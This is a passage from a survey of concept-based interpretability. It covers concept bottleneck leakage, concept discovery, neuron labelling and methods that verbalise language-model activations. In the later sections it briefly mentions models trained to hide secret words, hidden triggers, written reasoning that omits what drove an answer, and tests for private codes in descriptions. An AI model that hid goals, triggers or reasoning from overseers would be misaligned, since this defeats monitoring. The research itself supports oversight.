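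The robots allow a direct comparison because the true value of every concept is known. The figures below are the share of robots classified correctly, first without interventions and then after perfect corrections to all the concepts the model was unsure of. In the last three rows, the plain model is label-free.

| Where the concepts came from | Plain bottleneck | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|
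| The rule itself | 84.5% → 92.0% | 84.2% → 89.2% |
| Listed by annotators from a sample | 77.6% → 85.7% | 85.8% → 87.6% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% → 53.6% | 84.8% → 84.8% |
| Proposed by a language model | 72.7% → 64.1% | 85.3% → 85.2% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% → 68.4% | 83.8% → 83.7% |

The plain model was about 10 to 13 points less accurate with the automated concepts than with those from the rule, which may be acceptable where labels are too expensive. It is more worrying that, with CLIP's labels, correcting the plain model's concepts to match the robot reduced its accuracy almost to the 50% expected from guessing. The embedding model looks more stable, but only about 5% of robots received any correction on these concept sets. Its accuracy also hardly depended on which concepts it had, which raises doubts about how much its decisions depended on them.

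### What a concept value can hide

These models base each decision on numbers labeled with concepts, and a number can carry information that its label doesn't suggest. This weakens the usual argument that the models are transparent because every decision passes through the concepts.

A model might have a single concept, "red spot", with a weight of 100 and a bias of −55. A value of 0.51 gives a score of −4 and a probability of 0.02 for "flicker", while a value of 0.59 gives a score of 4 and a probability of 0.98. A reader would take both values to mean that a red spot is probably present, yet the model gives opposite answers. If training has led g to output 0.59 for flickers and 0.51 for other birds with a red spot, the decimals encode the species. This is leakage, which means that a concept value carries information about the answer that isn't part of the concept's meaning. Intervening on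 the concept removes that information, so a birder who confirms the red spot in both pictures by entering 1 will get "flicker" both times.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here ĉ is the exact value, c is the value rounded to 0 or 1, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer y. In the example, if half the birds with a red spot are flickers, the rounded value leaves one bit of uncertainty and the exact value leaves none, so one bit has leaked.

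The leaked information can have little to do with the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young", which helps it predict "male". The concept predictions can still be accurate, so testing their accuracy won't reveal the problem.

Joint training encourages leakage because it trains g to improve f's predictions. But *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that leakage persists when g is trained without any information about the task. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this happens because concept values are a projection of the image's data onto fewer dimensions, which preserves some of the data's structure.

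One test for leakage, described in *GlanceNets* (2022), uses handwritten digits. A model learns only the concepts "4" and "5", and a second classifier then uses those two values to tell odd from even in pictures of other digits. None of these pictures shows a 4 or a 5, so any accuracy above 50% must come from leakage. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a more general result. If a straight boundary can separate the classes in a network's activations, projecting the activations onto random directions will very probably keep the classes separable, as long as there are about as many directions as the activations have dimensions. A model with several hundred concepts could therefore be accurate even if all its concept names were nonsense.

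Skirzyński and colleagues ran a test on the robots that is easier to apply elsewhere. They rounded each model's own concept predictions to 0 or 1 and fed them back as if they were corrections. This changed no concept from present to absent or the reverse, yet accuracy with the automated concepts fell about as much as it had with the true values. Rounding also discards uncertainty, since a value of 0.51 may just mean that the detector is unsure, and this could explain some of the drop. But true values should more than make up for the lost uncertainty if f uses the concepts as named. They did so with the concepts from the rule and with the annotators' list, but not with the automated ones. Skirzyński and colleagues found the same drop on two real data sets.

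Measuring leakage on real data is harder than detecting it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* compares how well a simple classifier predicts the answer from the model's concept values with how well it does from the true concept labels, and counts any advantage of the model's values as leakage. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimated the leaked information directly on artificial data and found that the stability of the estimate depended on which classifier they used. Leakage scores from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking how each was computed.

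The obvious remedy is to round the values before passing them to f. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes this as preventing leakage but losing some accuracy. Under the formula above, rounding leaves nothing to leak, but 112 rounded values can still form a very large number of patterns. If a jointly trained model learned to report "red spot" whenever it recognised a flicker, whether or not a spot was present, its mistakes would pass that information to f.

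*Concept Flow Models* proposes a tree of small decisions, each with its own few concepts. With m branching points, a model would need m times as many random concepts to keep the classes separable, so it is harder to classify well with meaningless concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) compares ten designs on six properties, including resistance to leakage, and finds that none has all six.

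### The right concept from the wrong place

A model can also predict a concept correctly for the wrong reason. In the study described earlier, the model predicted other concepts from the same pixels as "dagger-shaped bill". *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used saliency maps to check where concept predictions came from, and Sinha and Zhang report that the maps covered irrelevant background as well as the relevant parts. They also describe an experiment in which models still output values for a concept when the relevant part of the picture was completely hidden.

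The labels may be part of the cause. In the bird collection, annotators disagreed so often that Koh and colleagues used a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", including one whose wings are behind a branch. A network can therefore predict the label correctly by recognising the crow from its head, without using the wings at all. A user would then read that the bird is a crow because its wings are black, when the network inferred black wings because the bird looked like a crow.

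Even so, the concepts can make a model less dependent on irrelevant cues. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as forest paths, then paired the species with different backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 63% of the test photographs, and the bottleneck models in 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept like "black wings", so in training it appeared against many backgrounds, and the background did little to predict it. The concept error rate was still about twice as high as on the original photographs, at 7%, so the concept predictions probably still depended somewhat on the background.

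The remedies that Sinha and Zhang list include designs that tie each concept to a region of the picture. These designs address only location, so a network that computes its "black wings" score from the wing can still encode the species in the score's decimals.

### Missing concepts and side channels

Correcting concepts can't supply one that isn't on the list. The annotators' list for the robots was incomplete by design. It named six types of foot, but 40% of the test robots had one of four others. All the foot concepts were correctly "absent" for those robots, so the model had no way to represent whether the feet were pointed or flat. With every concept corrected, it classified 77% of them correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. The concept embedding model did encode the foot shape. A probe trained on the robots with unfamiliar feet identified it with 99% accuracy, but probes trained on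 the familiar types were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The model's own f was also trained on familiar feet, and it made little use of the information.

Outside a laboratory, concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a strict bottleneck loses accuracy when a concept is missing. Espinosa Zarlenga (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026) therefore argues that a practical model needs some way to use information the concepts omit. One way is a side channel, a set of unnamed values that f receives along with the concepts. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a side channel makes it impossible to intervene cleanly on a single concept. If a birder corrects "white back", the unnamed values may still contain the model's original information about the back.

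Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy is an additional loss, which penalises wrong answers given when all the named concepts have their true values:

L_int = average task loss after setting every concept to its true value

This rewards f for using the corrected concepts and reserves the unnamed values for whatever the concepts leave out. In a test on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a strict bottleneck with independent training recognised 47.6% of the species. A model with 500 additional unnamed values, trained with a heavy penalty, recognised 73.3%, and interventions raised its accuracy further. Without the penalty, large side channels had made interventions almost useless. Both models predicted the named concepts about equally well.

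The penalty alone was enough to make units represent concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga overwrote 22 units of an ordinary network with true concept values during training, but never trained them to predict the concepts. Interventions on these units then improved the network's answers. When only one of two pictures contained a concept, the matching unit had a higher value for that picture about 81% of the time.

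*In Defense of Information Leakage* also disputes that a side channel makes a model less interpretable. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five values with the largest weights. The lists for the strict model and the one with the side channel shared 4.3 entries on average, nearly as many as the lists for two strict models trained from different random starting points (4.5). Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that people who accept the strict model as interpretable have no reason to reject the one with the side channel.

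The overlap shows that the named concepts kept their roles, but counting the five largest weights does not measure how much the other 500 values contribute together, and many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. The accuracies also imply that the two models give different answers for at least a quarter of the photographs, and the 22 concepts cannot explain what the side channel added there. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that well-controlled leakage about the task can be useful when concepts are missing, but that leakage from one concept into another is always undesirable.

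Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete list also gives only a partial explanation and is less accurate. That is a fair point about which model to use, but users still need to know how partial the explanation is. One could hold the unnamed values at their averages, run the model again and report, alongside the concepts, whether the decision changed.

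## Concepts discovered in the activations and shown by examples

Bottleneck models and TCAV usually start from a list of concepts, but discovery methods don't need one. Poché and colleagues divide the discovery process into four steps. The analyst first splits the network at some layer and collects activations for many inputs, then learns a set of concepts from them, works out what each concept means, and estimates how much each one matters to the output.

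### Factorising the activations

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) starts with the pictures that a network has assigned to one class, such as "shovel". It includes the wrongly classified ones, since these can reveal biases that the correct ones would hide. It cuts random crops from the pictures, enlarges them to the network's input size, and records the activation h(x) of each crop, averaged over all positions. An earlier method without this averaging treated grass at the bottom of a picture and grass at the top as two concepts. Another method cut out regions along their outlines and filled in the rest, which can add patterns that weren't in the picture. Crops are safer because many networks are trained on them.

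The activations form a table A with one row per crop and one column per unit. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates A by the product of two smaller tables:

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each column of W is a concept direction, and each row of U shows how much of each concept is present in one crop. The analyst chooses the number of concepts.

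Suppose a layer has three units, and three image crops have the activations (4, 2, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 6). The concepts w₁ = (2, 1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1, 3) reproduce these activations exactly. The first crop's activations are 2w₁, the second's are w₂, and the third's are w₁ + 2w₂. If the first crop shows a wooden handle and the second shows snow, the analyst will call the concepts "handle" and "snow" and read the third crop as a mixture of the two.

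The method allows no negative numbers, so concepts can add together but not cancel each other out. They therefore tend to represent parts of things. The method requires a layer whose activations are never negative, which many networks have.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that other discovery methods solve the same problem under different restrictions. K-means clustering allows each crop only one concept, so the third crop would have to count as either handle or snow. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows negative numbers but requires perpendicular directions. It gives the closest approximation, but because it finds whatever varies most, its concepts for the class "dog" may leave out the dog's head if every picture contains one.

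### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds activations from concepts, but a small network ψ, trained together with W, computes the amounts. For a single activation a, the objective is

minimise ‖a − uWᵀ‖², where u = ψ(a) and at most K entries of u differ from zero

Some versions penalise large entries of u instead of fixing K. Factorisation requires solving a small optimisation problem for every new picture, while a trained autoencoder computes u in one pass. The autoencoder usually has many more concepts than the layer has units, because one unit can take part in several concepts and the layer may therefore encode more concepts than units.

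The limit K can force the approximation to leave out an important concept. With w₁ and w₂ from the example and K = 1, the best approximation of the third crop is 2.1w₂ = (0, 2.1, 6.3). Its squared error of 4.9 is small compared with the activation's squared length of 49, but it leaves out the handle. If the rest of the network computes the "shovel" score as 0.5 times the first unit plus 0.1 times the third, the original activation scores 1.6 and the rebuilt one 0.63, because the handle contributed 1.0 of the 1.6. Neither this objective nor the one for factorisation includes the network's output, so both can drop the concept that mattered most to the decision.

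### Estimating importance

To find out which concepts the network uses, Fel and colleagues multiply the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, pass the rebuilt activation through the rest of the network, and record how much the class score Y varies. The total Sobol index of concept i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all other multipliers)] / Var(Y)

The Sobol index of concept i is the share of the score's variance that remains, on average, when only concept i may change. For the third crop, the score is 1.0 times the multiplier for the handle plus 0.6 times the multiplier for the snow. The variances are in the ratio 1 to 0.36, so the index is 0.74 for the handle and 0.26 for the snow. The handle has more influence on the score, although the snow has the larger amount in U. In tests on more than 100,000 pictures, removing concepts in the order of their Sobol indices reduced the class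 score faster than removing them in the order of their TCAV scores.

One network mislabelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". Fel and colleagues interpreted the two concepts that most influenced this label as dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow. An ordinary saliency map for the same mistake did not show either concept.

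### Crops and concept images

The simplest way to show a concept to a user is to display the image crops that contain the most of it. For the class "chain saw", such crops appeared to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Fel and colleagues also trace the amount of each concept back to the pixels to produce a heatmap for each one.

Sometimes the crops have no obvious theme, because late layers merge different concepts that belong to the same class. In that case, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops with the largest amounts of the concept and factorise them again at an earlier layer. To test whether this helps, they asked 73 volunteers to pick out the one crop in a set of five that came from a different concept of the same class. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Machine-learning experts were right 70.2% of the time for the original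 concepts and 74.8% for the subdivided ones. Non-experts were right 61.1% and 67.0% of the time, and only the non-experts' improvement was statistically significant.

Crops chosen by activation show what a concept responds to, which may differ from what the network uses it for. The concept relevance propagation of Achtibat and colleagues, which produced the concepts for the Northern Flicker, chooses its pictures by relevance instead. It starts with the class score and distributes it backwards through the layers. A unit j that has received relevance Rⱼ passes it down in proportion to what each lower unit i contributed:

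Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to unit j. If two lower units contributed 3 and 1, a relevance of 2 splits into 1.5 and 0.5. To isolate one concept, the method sets the relevance of all other channels in the same layer to zero before continuing down to the pixels. The concept images for a channel are the images in which it receives the most relevance for a chosen class, so one channel can have different concept images for different classes.

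In a photograph of a safe, for example, several channels responded to a watermark. Judging by the pictures that activated them most, these channels detected white strokes. The pictures with the highest relevance showed that the network used them for written characters. Switching off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark showed that the watermark helped the network recognise the safe but was not essential.

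Channels that look interchangeable when judged by activation can also affect a model's decisions differently. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that responded to buttons and keys. For the class "remote control", the two channels for round buttons counted in favour and the one for rectangular keyboard keys counted against. For "laptop", these effects were reversed. The fourth channel had little effect on either class but was highly relevant for typewriter keyboards.

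When a concept is shown only through example images, users have to work out what the images have in common. They don't have to do this if the concept is labeled, but a person or an automated method has to supply the label.

### Automatic labels

People can name a handful of channels by looking at pictures, but a large network has thousands of them. SemanticLens, the system Dreyer and colleagues used on the melanoma classifier, automates the work with CLIP, which represents pictures and phrases as points in the same space. For each neuron it takes the pictures that activate it most (30 in the main experiments) and crops them to the relevant part. It then averages their positions in CLIP's space. Call the result ϑ. The score of a candidate label is

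cos(ϑ, label) − cos(ϑ, empty label)

where cos is the cosine similarity. The second term removes the similarity that any picture would have to a blank phrase. The neuron gets the label with the highest score, or none if every score is too low. An analyst can also search in the other direction, by typing "watermark" and retrieving the neurons closest to it.

Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the class "ox" in a classifier trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Some important neurons matched none of the labels, and the pictures that activated them showed palm trees, Indian people and watermarks. The network also relied on carts. To check whether these cues affected the output, the researchers generated pictures without an ox. Pictures with only a person, a palm tree or a cart received scores that were easy to distinguish from those of real oxen. When all three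 appeared together, "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. An audit of 26 more classes found reliance on irrelevant or background concepts in every one, including snow for "shovel".

### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

If a neuron responds to 3,000 pictures, the 30 with the highest activation are only 1% of them, and a label based on those 30 may be wrong about the rest. One of the channels that responded to the watermark on the safe also responded to watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The network used the same channel to detect the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs. Achtibat and colleagues therefore warn that removing the channel to fix the fault could make the network worse at classes that use it legitimately. The label "watermark" would leave out the whiskers and threads, while "thin white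 lines" would cover all these cases but would not lead readers to suspect a watermark.

Labels can also miss most of the neurons that encode a concept. In the melanoma classifier, Dreyer and colleagues found neurons labelled as rulers, plasters and reddened skin, none of which should influence the diagnosis. They used such labels to choose 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output, and removed them. When they tinted test pictures red, accuracy on harmless lesions still fell by more than 20%. Retraining the network on pictures with artificial rulers, plasters and redness worked much better. The labels on the 40 neurons may have been correct, but other neurons must also have carried information about redness, either under different labels or too weakly for redness to dominate their strongest examples. An explanation that listed only the neurons labelled "red skin" would have greatly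 understated the network's dependence on colour.

A better test of a label is whether it predicts how the unit responds to new inputs. In one such test for language models, a language model writes a label for a unit based on texts that activate it. The model then predicts the unit's activations on other texts using only the label. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. If the other texts are again the ones that activate the unit most strongly, the test misses the unit's weaker activations, just as the label does.

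SemanticLens also has a clarity score, the average similarity between a neuron's example pictures in CLIP's space. In studies with more than 218 participants, this and two related measures agreed well with human judgement (correlations above 0.74). But the clarity score covers only the pictures that activate the neuron most strongly. A neuron could score high because those pictures show watermarks, even if it also responds to spider webs.

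Many discovered concepts have no clear theme even in their strongest examples. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 concepts for each of seven collections of texts, such as hotel reviews and news articles. The concepts were found with Cockatiel, which applies the same kind of factorisation as CRAFT to language models, and a language model summarised each one from its five best examples. Depending on the collection, 35% to 65% of the concepts had a clear meaning.

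### One network, several sets of concepts

Two networks can have different concepts because they learned different things. Dreyer and colleagues compared two networks of the same design. The first used one mop-like concept for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. The second, trained more extensively, had a separate concept for the dog. Getting different concepts from repeated analyses of a single network is more worrying.

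In the shovel example, this can happen if the analyst's sample contains only two crops, both mixtures of handle and snow, with the activations (4, 3, 3) and (2, 3, 6). The old concepts still reproduce these activations exactly, as 2w₁ + w₂ and w₁ + 2w₂. But the two mixtures can also serve as the concepts, with each crop containing one unit of its own concept. An analyst who used the old concepts would report "handle" and "snow", while one who used the mixtures would report "handle with some snow" and "snow with some handle".

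The approximation error is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between them. Preferring few active concepts makes the problem worse here. With K = 1, an autoencoder can reproduce both crops only if it learns the mixtures. A larger autoencoder might learn all four concepts and use "handle" only for handles without snow. Changing the number of concepts can therefore change what each one means. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a factorisation is generally not unique. Their algorithm is only guaranteed to find a local optimum, which can depend on where it starts.

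*A Holistic Approach* measured how much this matters in practice by repeating the analysis on different sets of 1,000 pictures from the same class, pairing the most similar concepts and computing how far apart their directions were. The table gives the averages over ten classes for one widely used image classifier. Lower values are better for error and instability.

| Method | Relative error of the rebuilt activations | Amounts equal to zero | Instability |
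|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0% | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 95% | 0.08 |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.57 | 44% | 0.14 |

On two other networks, factorisation had instability scores of 0.16 and 0.17, while PCA scored above 0.4. If the measure is one minus the cosine similarity, as its description suggests, 0.14 corresponds to an angle of about 31 degrees between two versions of the same concept. Many concepts could keep their names despite a difference of that size, but it isn't safe to assume that they do.

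The comparison also favours the two more stable methods. In a layer without negative activations, their concept directions contain no negative numbers either, so even unrelated concepts point in somewhat similar directions, while PCA's directions can point anywhere. A fairer baseline would be the distance between two different concepts of the same class. The comparison did not include sparse autoencoders, which use far more concepts, so there is no reason to expect the figures for factorisation to hold for them. Poché and colleagues' software includes a stability measure that analysts can use to check their own results.

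An unstable explanation can still be true. The concepts of the handle and the snow reproduce the same activations as the two mixtures, so they lead to the same output. But an analyst who reports that the network "has a concept of snow" is partly describing a choice of method, sample and number of concepts. The claim would be much stronger if the concept appeared again with a different sample and a different number of concepts.

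### Selecting concepts that people understand

If many discovered concepts are unintelligible, one response is to train the model until they make sense. Sun and colleagues do this with ECO-Concept, a text classifier that learns 20 concepts without labels. Each concept spreads its attention over the words of a text, and the decision is a weighted sum of the total attention each concept has paid. GPT-4o looks at the ten texts with the strongest attention and summarises what the concept responds to. A smaller language model reads the summary and marks the words it would expect the concept to respond to in other texts. Training then penalises

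importance of the concept × (the concept's attention − the marked words)²

summed over the words. If GPT-4o finds no meaning in a concept, the target is zero everywhere, so training suppresses the concept.

After this last stage of training, 60% to 85% of the concepts had a clear meaning, compared with 35% to 65% for Cockatiel. People also found the odd one out among four examples more often, in 70% to 90% of cases compared with 63% to 85%. Much of the advantage seems to come from the basic design. Judging by the paper's figures for what appears to be the model before the last stage, that stage added one meaningful concept out of 20 on five of the seven collections, three on beer reviews and none on tweets. Accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points and stayed level with or above that of an ordinary network.

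There is a good case for selecting concepts in this way, because a list of patterns that nobody can interpret doesn't help a user predict what the model will do, even if the list is accurate. Participants who saw ECO-Concept's explanations correctly predicted its verdicts on beer reviews 98.3% of the time, compared with 80.8% for people without explanations. On news articles the figures were 86.7% and 70.8%. ECO-Concept also changes the model itself, rather than describing a fixed model in more pleasing terms, and the decision still depends only on the 20 totals that the explanation reports. Factorisation is easier to interpret than PCA and only slightly less accurate, with a relative error of 0.57 instead of 0.54.

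The totals may still contain more information than their summaries suggest. A language model's activation for one word also encodes the words around it, so a concept that attends to "golden yellow" and is summarised as "appearance" may encode the reviewer's overall opinion of the beer. This would be leakage, as in other bottleneck models. When training suppresses a concept without a clear meaning, the information it contributed may move into a concept with a clear summary. Accuracy was nearly unchanged, which fits this explanation as well as the more favourable one that the suppressed concepts were unnecessary. The language models assess each concept on the texts where its attention is strongest, so they would probably not detect what it does elsewhere.

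Selecting concepts is riskier when the model doesn't change. ConEx, a method by Elisha and colleagues that draws a map for each concept, starts with concept names that a language model proposes for a class. A segmentation model looks for these concepts in the pictures, and ConEx keeps the ones that occur often and cover the object well. The resulting concepts are all easy to understand. But in pictures of a shovel in snow, the procedure favours parts of the shovel over the snow, regardless of which the network uses. Elisha and colleagues suggest that relying on human-aligned concepts may reduce the influence of background artifacts on explanations. If the network depends on such artifacts, this would make the explanation less accurate.

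Concepts that people can't readily name are worth keeping, because neurons that mattered for "ox" but matched no label reflected some of the network's worst faults. An explanation for users can leave such concepts out, but it should report how much they contributed, as it should for a side channel. The unnamed concepts are the ones for developers to inspect first.

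## Descriptions of activations in plain language

Labelling a discovered concept means finding a word for what its examples have in common. Activation verbalisation uses a language model trained to translate an activation directly into sentences, without comparing examples. In the work so far, the activations also come from language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an activation for every token at every layer. A description therefore covers one layer at one or a few points in the text.

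These descriptions are easy to confuse with the reasoning that many language models write before they answer. The model generates that reasoning token by token, like the answer. It is not read from the activations, and it can omit what determined the answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed articles from the evidence given to a forecasting model. In 23% of the cases where an article had a large influence, the forecast changed but the written reasoning did not. Changes in the reasoning correlated weakly with changes in the forecast (0.22), while the output of probes on the model's activations followed the forecast more closely (0.57). But a probe returns only a number for the one property it has learned to detect, in this case whether the forecast was correct.

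### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations in ordinary words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by further training a copy of the model they want to study. The oracle receives a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", preceded by one placeholder token for each activation. After its second layer, the placeholder has an activation h of its own. The researchers add the activation v from the studied model, scaled to the same length as h:

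h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2), h has length 5, so h′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The oracle's other layers then process h′ as usual.

Training used about a million examples whose answers were known from the text. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, others were yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the rest required the oracle to produce up to 20 tokens from before or after the activations. An oracle trained this way might just rebuild the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this makes oracles hard to evaluate, because one that only rebuilds text can score as well as one that reads more from the activation.

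Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested their oracle on information that was not in the text. Some models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On hidden instructions that the models had to decode, it scored 59% against 52%. Other models had learned facts about 100 invented people. The oracle was given the activations for a sentence that contained only a person's name. It correctly stated a fact about the person, such as their favourite food, about 14% of the time for three openly available models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

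The oracle had never seen those facts in its own training, so its correct answers must have drawn on the activations. Most of its answers were still wrong, perhaps because the facts were weakly encoded. The studied models themselves did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about them. The oracle also had not learned to express uncertainty, so its wrong answers sound as confident as its correct ones.

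### Turning an activation into text and back

The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rewording the question shifted the scores of their own oracles by up to 10%. Their main method needs no question. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they studied.

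A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the studied model. The verbaliser V turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor R, which has only the layers up to the one under study, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

over many activations, all scaled to length 1. The text takes the place of the few active units in a sparse autoencoder. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions, and those that lead to a smaller error earn a higher reward. The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean activation. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

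This objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries of the text before each activation, written by another Claude model that was told to focus on what a language model would have in mind at that point. A penalty then kept the verbaliser close to this style. The descriptions sound like reports of a model's thoughts partly because the first training examples did.

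In one case study, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed related words such as "carrots". They rebuilt one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, then added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

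In another case, an early version of the same model answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions had mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

The descriptions also contain false claims. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking any hypothesis with another method.

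### Learning to predict experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on explanations that other methods had already produced. They asked three kinds of question:

- What inputs activate this feature? For a sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
- What happens if an activation changes? The model reads "Paris is the capital of", but one of its activations comes from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to say whether the answer changes, and to what.
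- What happens if part of the input is missing? The model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "Hint: B". The explainer has to say what the answer would be without the hint.

| Question | Trained copy of the studied model | A different trained model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs that activate a feature | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Effect of changing an activation | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
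| Effect of removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

In the first row, a language model rated how similar each answer was to a reference label, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the other rows, an answer counted as correct only if it was right about both whether the output changed and what it became. The researchers chose the hints so that about half changed the output, but the untrained copy predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. Asking a model directly is therefore a poor way to find out whether it relied on a hint.

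Li and colleagues attribute the trained copy's advantage to its privileged access to its own workings. For features, a model closely related to the studied one did just as well as the copy (77.0), so similar activations may be enough.

For the questions about activations and hints, training rewards the explainer for correctly predicting what the studied model does. But this method requires thousands of experiments first, and the explainer learns to answer only the kinds of questions those experiments covered. Li and colleagues warn that better self-explanations could make users overestimate how trustworthy a model is. They want such explanations checked by experiment whenever the stakes are high.

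### What a model is ready to put into words

Part of what a model computes may be impossible to express in words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, examines which representations can be verbalised. Their method measures how an activation affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts, to identify the concepts the model is ready to put into words at that point (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The paper draws a comparison with global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which a small part of the brain's processing is available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most of it stays automatic. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the reportable part of the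 model's processing as occupying a band of intermediate layers.

If this is right, a model can describe only part of its own processing. A separately trained verbaliser might do better because it receives the whole activation, but it starts as a copy of the model and could miss the same things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a hidden trigger might be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods could detect it.

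### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to using reconstruction as the test of a description. Their argument has four premises:

1. A natural language autoencoder scores a description by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.
2. To get a good match, a description only has to tell the reconstructor which activation it came from.
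3. A description can do this and still be false about what the activation does in the model.
4. A description is a faithful explanation only if what it says about the activation's role is true.

A good match between the rebuilt activation and the original therefore does not show that the description is faithful. In their example, a description states that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and the second explains what it does. If the reconstructor needs only the first part, the second could be replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the match would be just as good. If the second part does affect the rebuilt activation, it is rewarded for bringing that activation closer to the original, whether or not the explanation is true.

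A toy case with three activations supports the third premise. The first two lead a model to apologise, one for a late parcel and the other for a refused refund. The third leads it to congratulate someone.

| Activation | Short, true description | False description |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | about to apologise | about to tell a joke |
| (0, 1) | about to apologise | about to switch to Russian |
| (−1, 0) | about to congratulate | about to add two numbers |

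With the false descriptions, the reconstructor can learn to return (1, 0) for the joke, (0, 1) for Russian and (−1, 0) for the sum, so the error is zero and the share of variance explained is 1. With the true descriptions, it can't distinguish the two apologies, so it does best by returning their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), for both, which gives a total squared error of 1. Always guessing the mean activation would give 2.67, so the true descriptions explain 1 − 1/2.67 = 0.63 of the variance. Longer true descriptions that mentioned the parcel and the refund could also reach 1, the maximum.

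The toy reconstructor memorises three pairs, whereas a real one has to handle activations it has never seen. A real verbaliser also starts from summaries of the actual text, so it is unlikely to call every apology a joke. The summaries offer less protection against false claims about what the model is doing, because the model that wrote them could only guess at that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their descriptions contained a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so most of the information lies in their meaning rather than their exact wording. But the false descriptions in the toy case could pass the same test, because "about to tell a joke" still differs from the other two in French.

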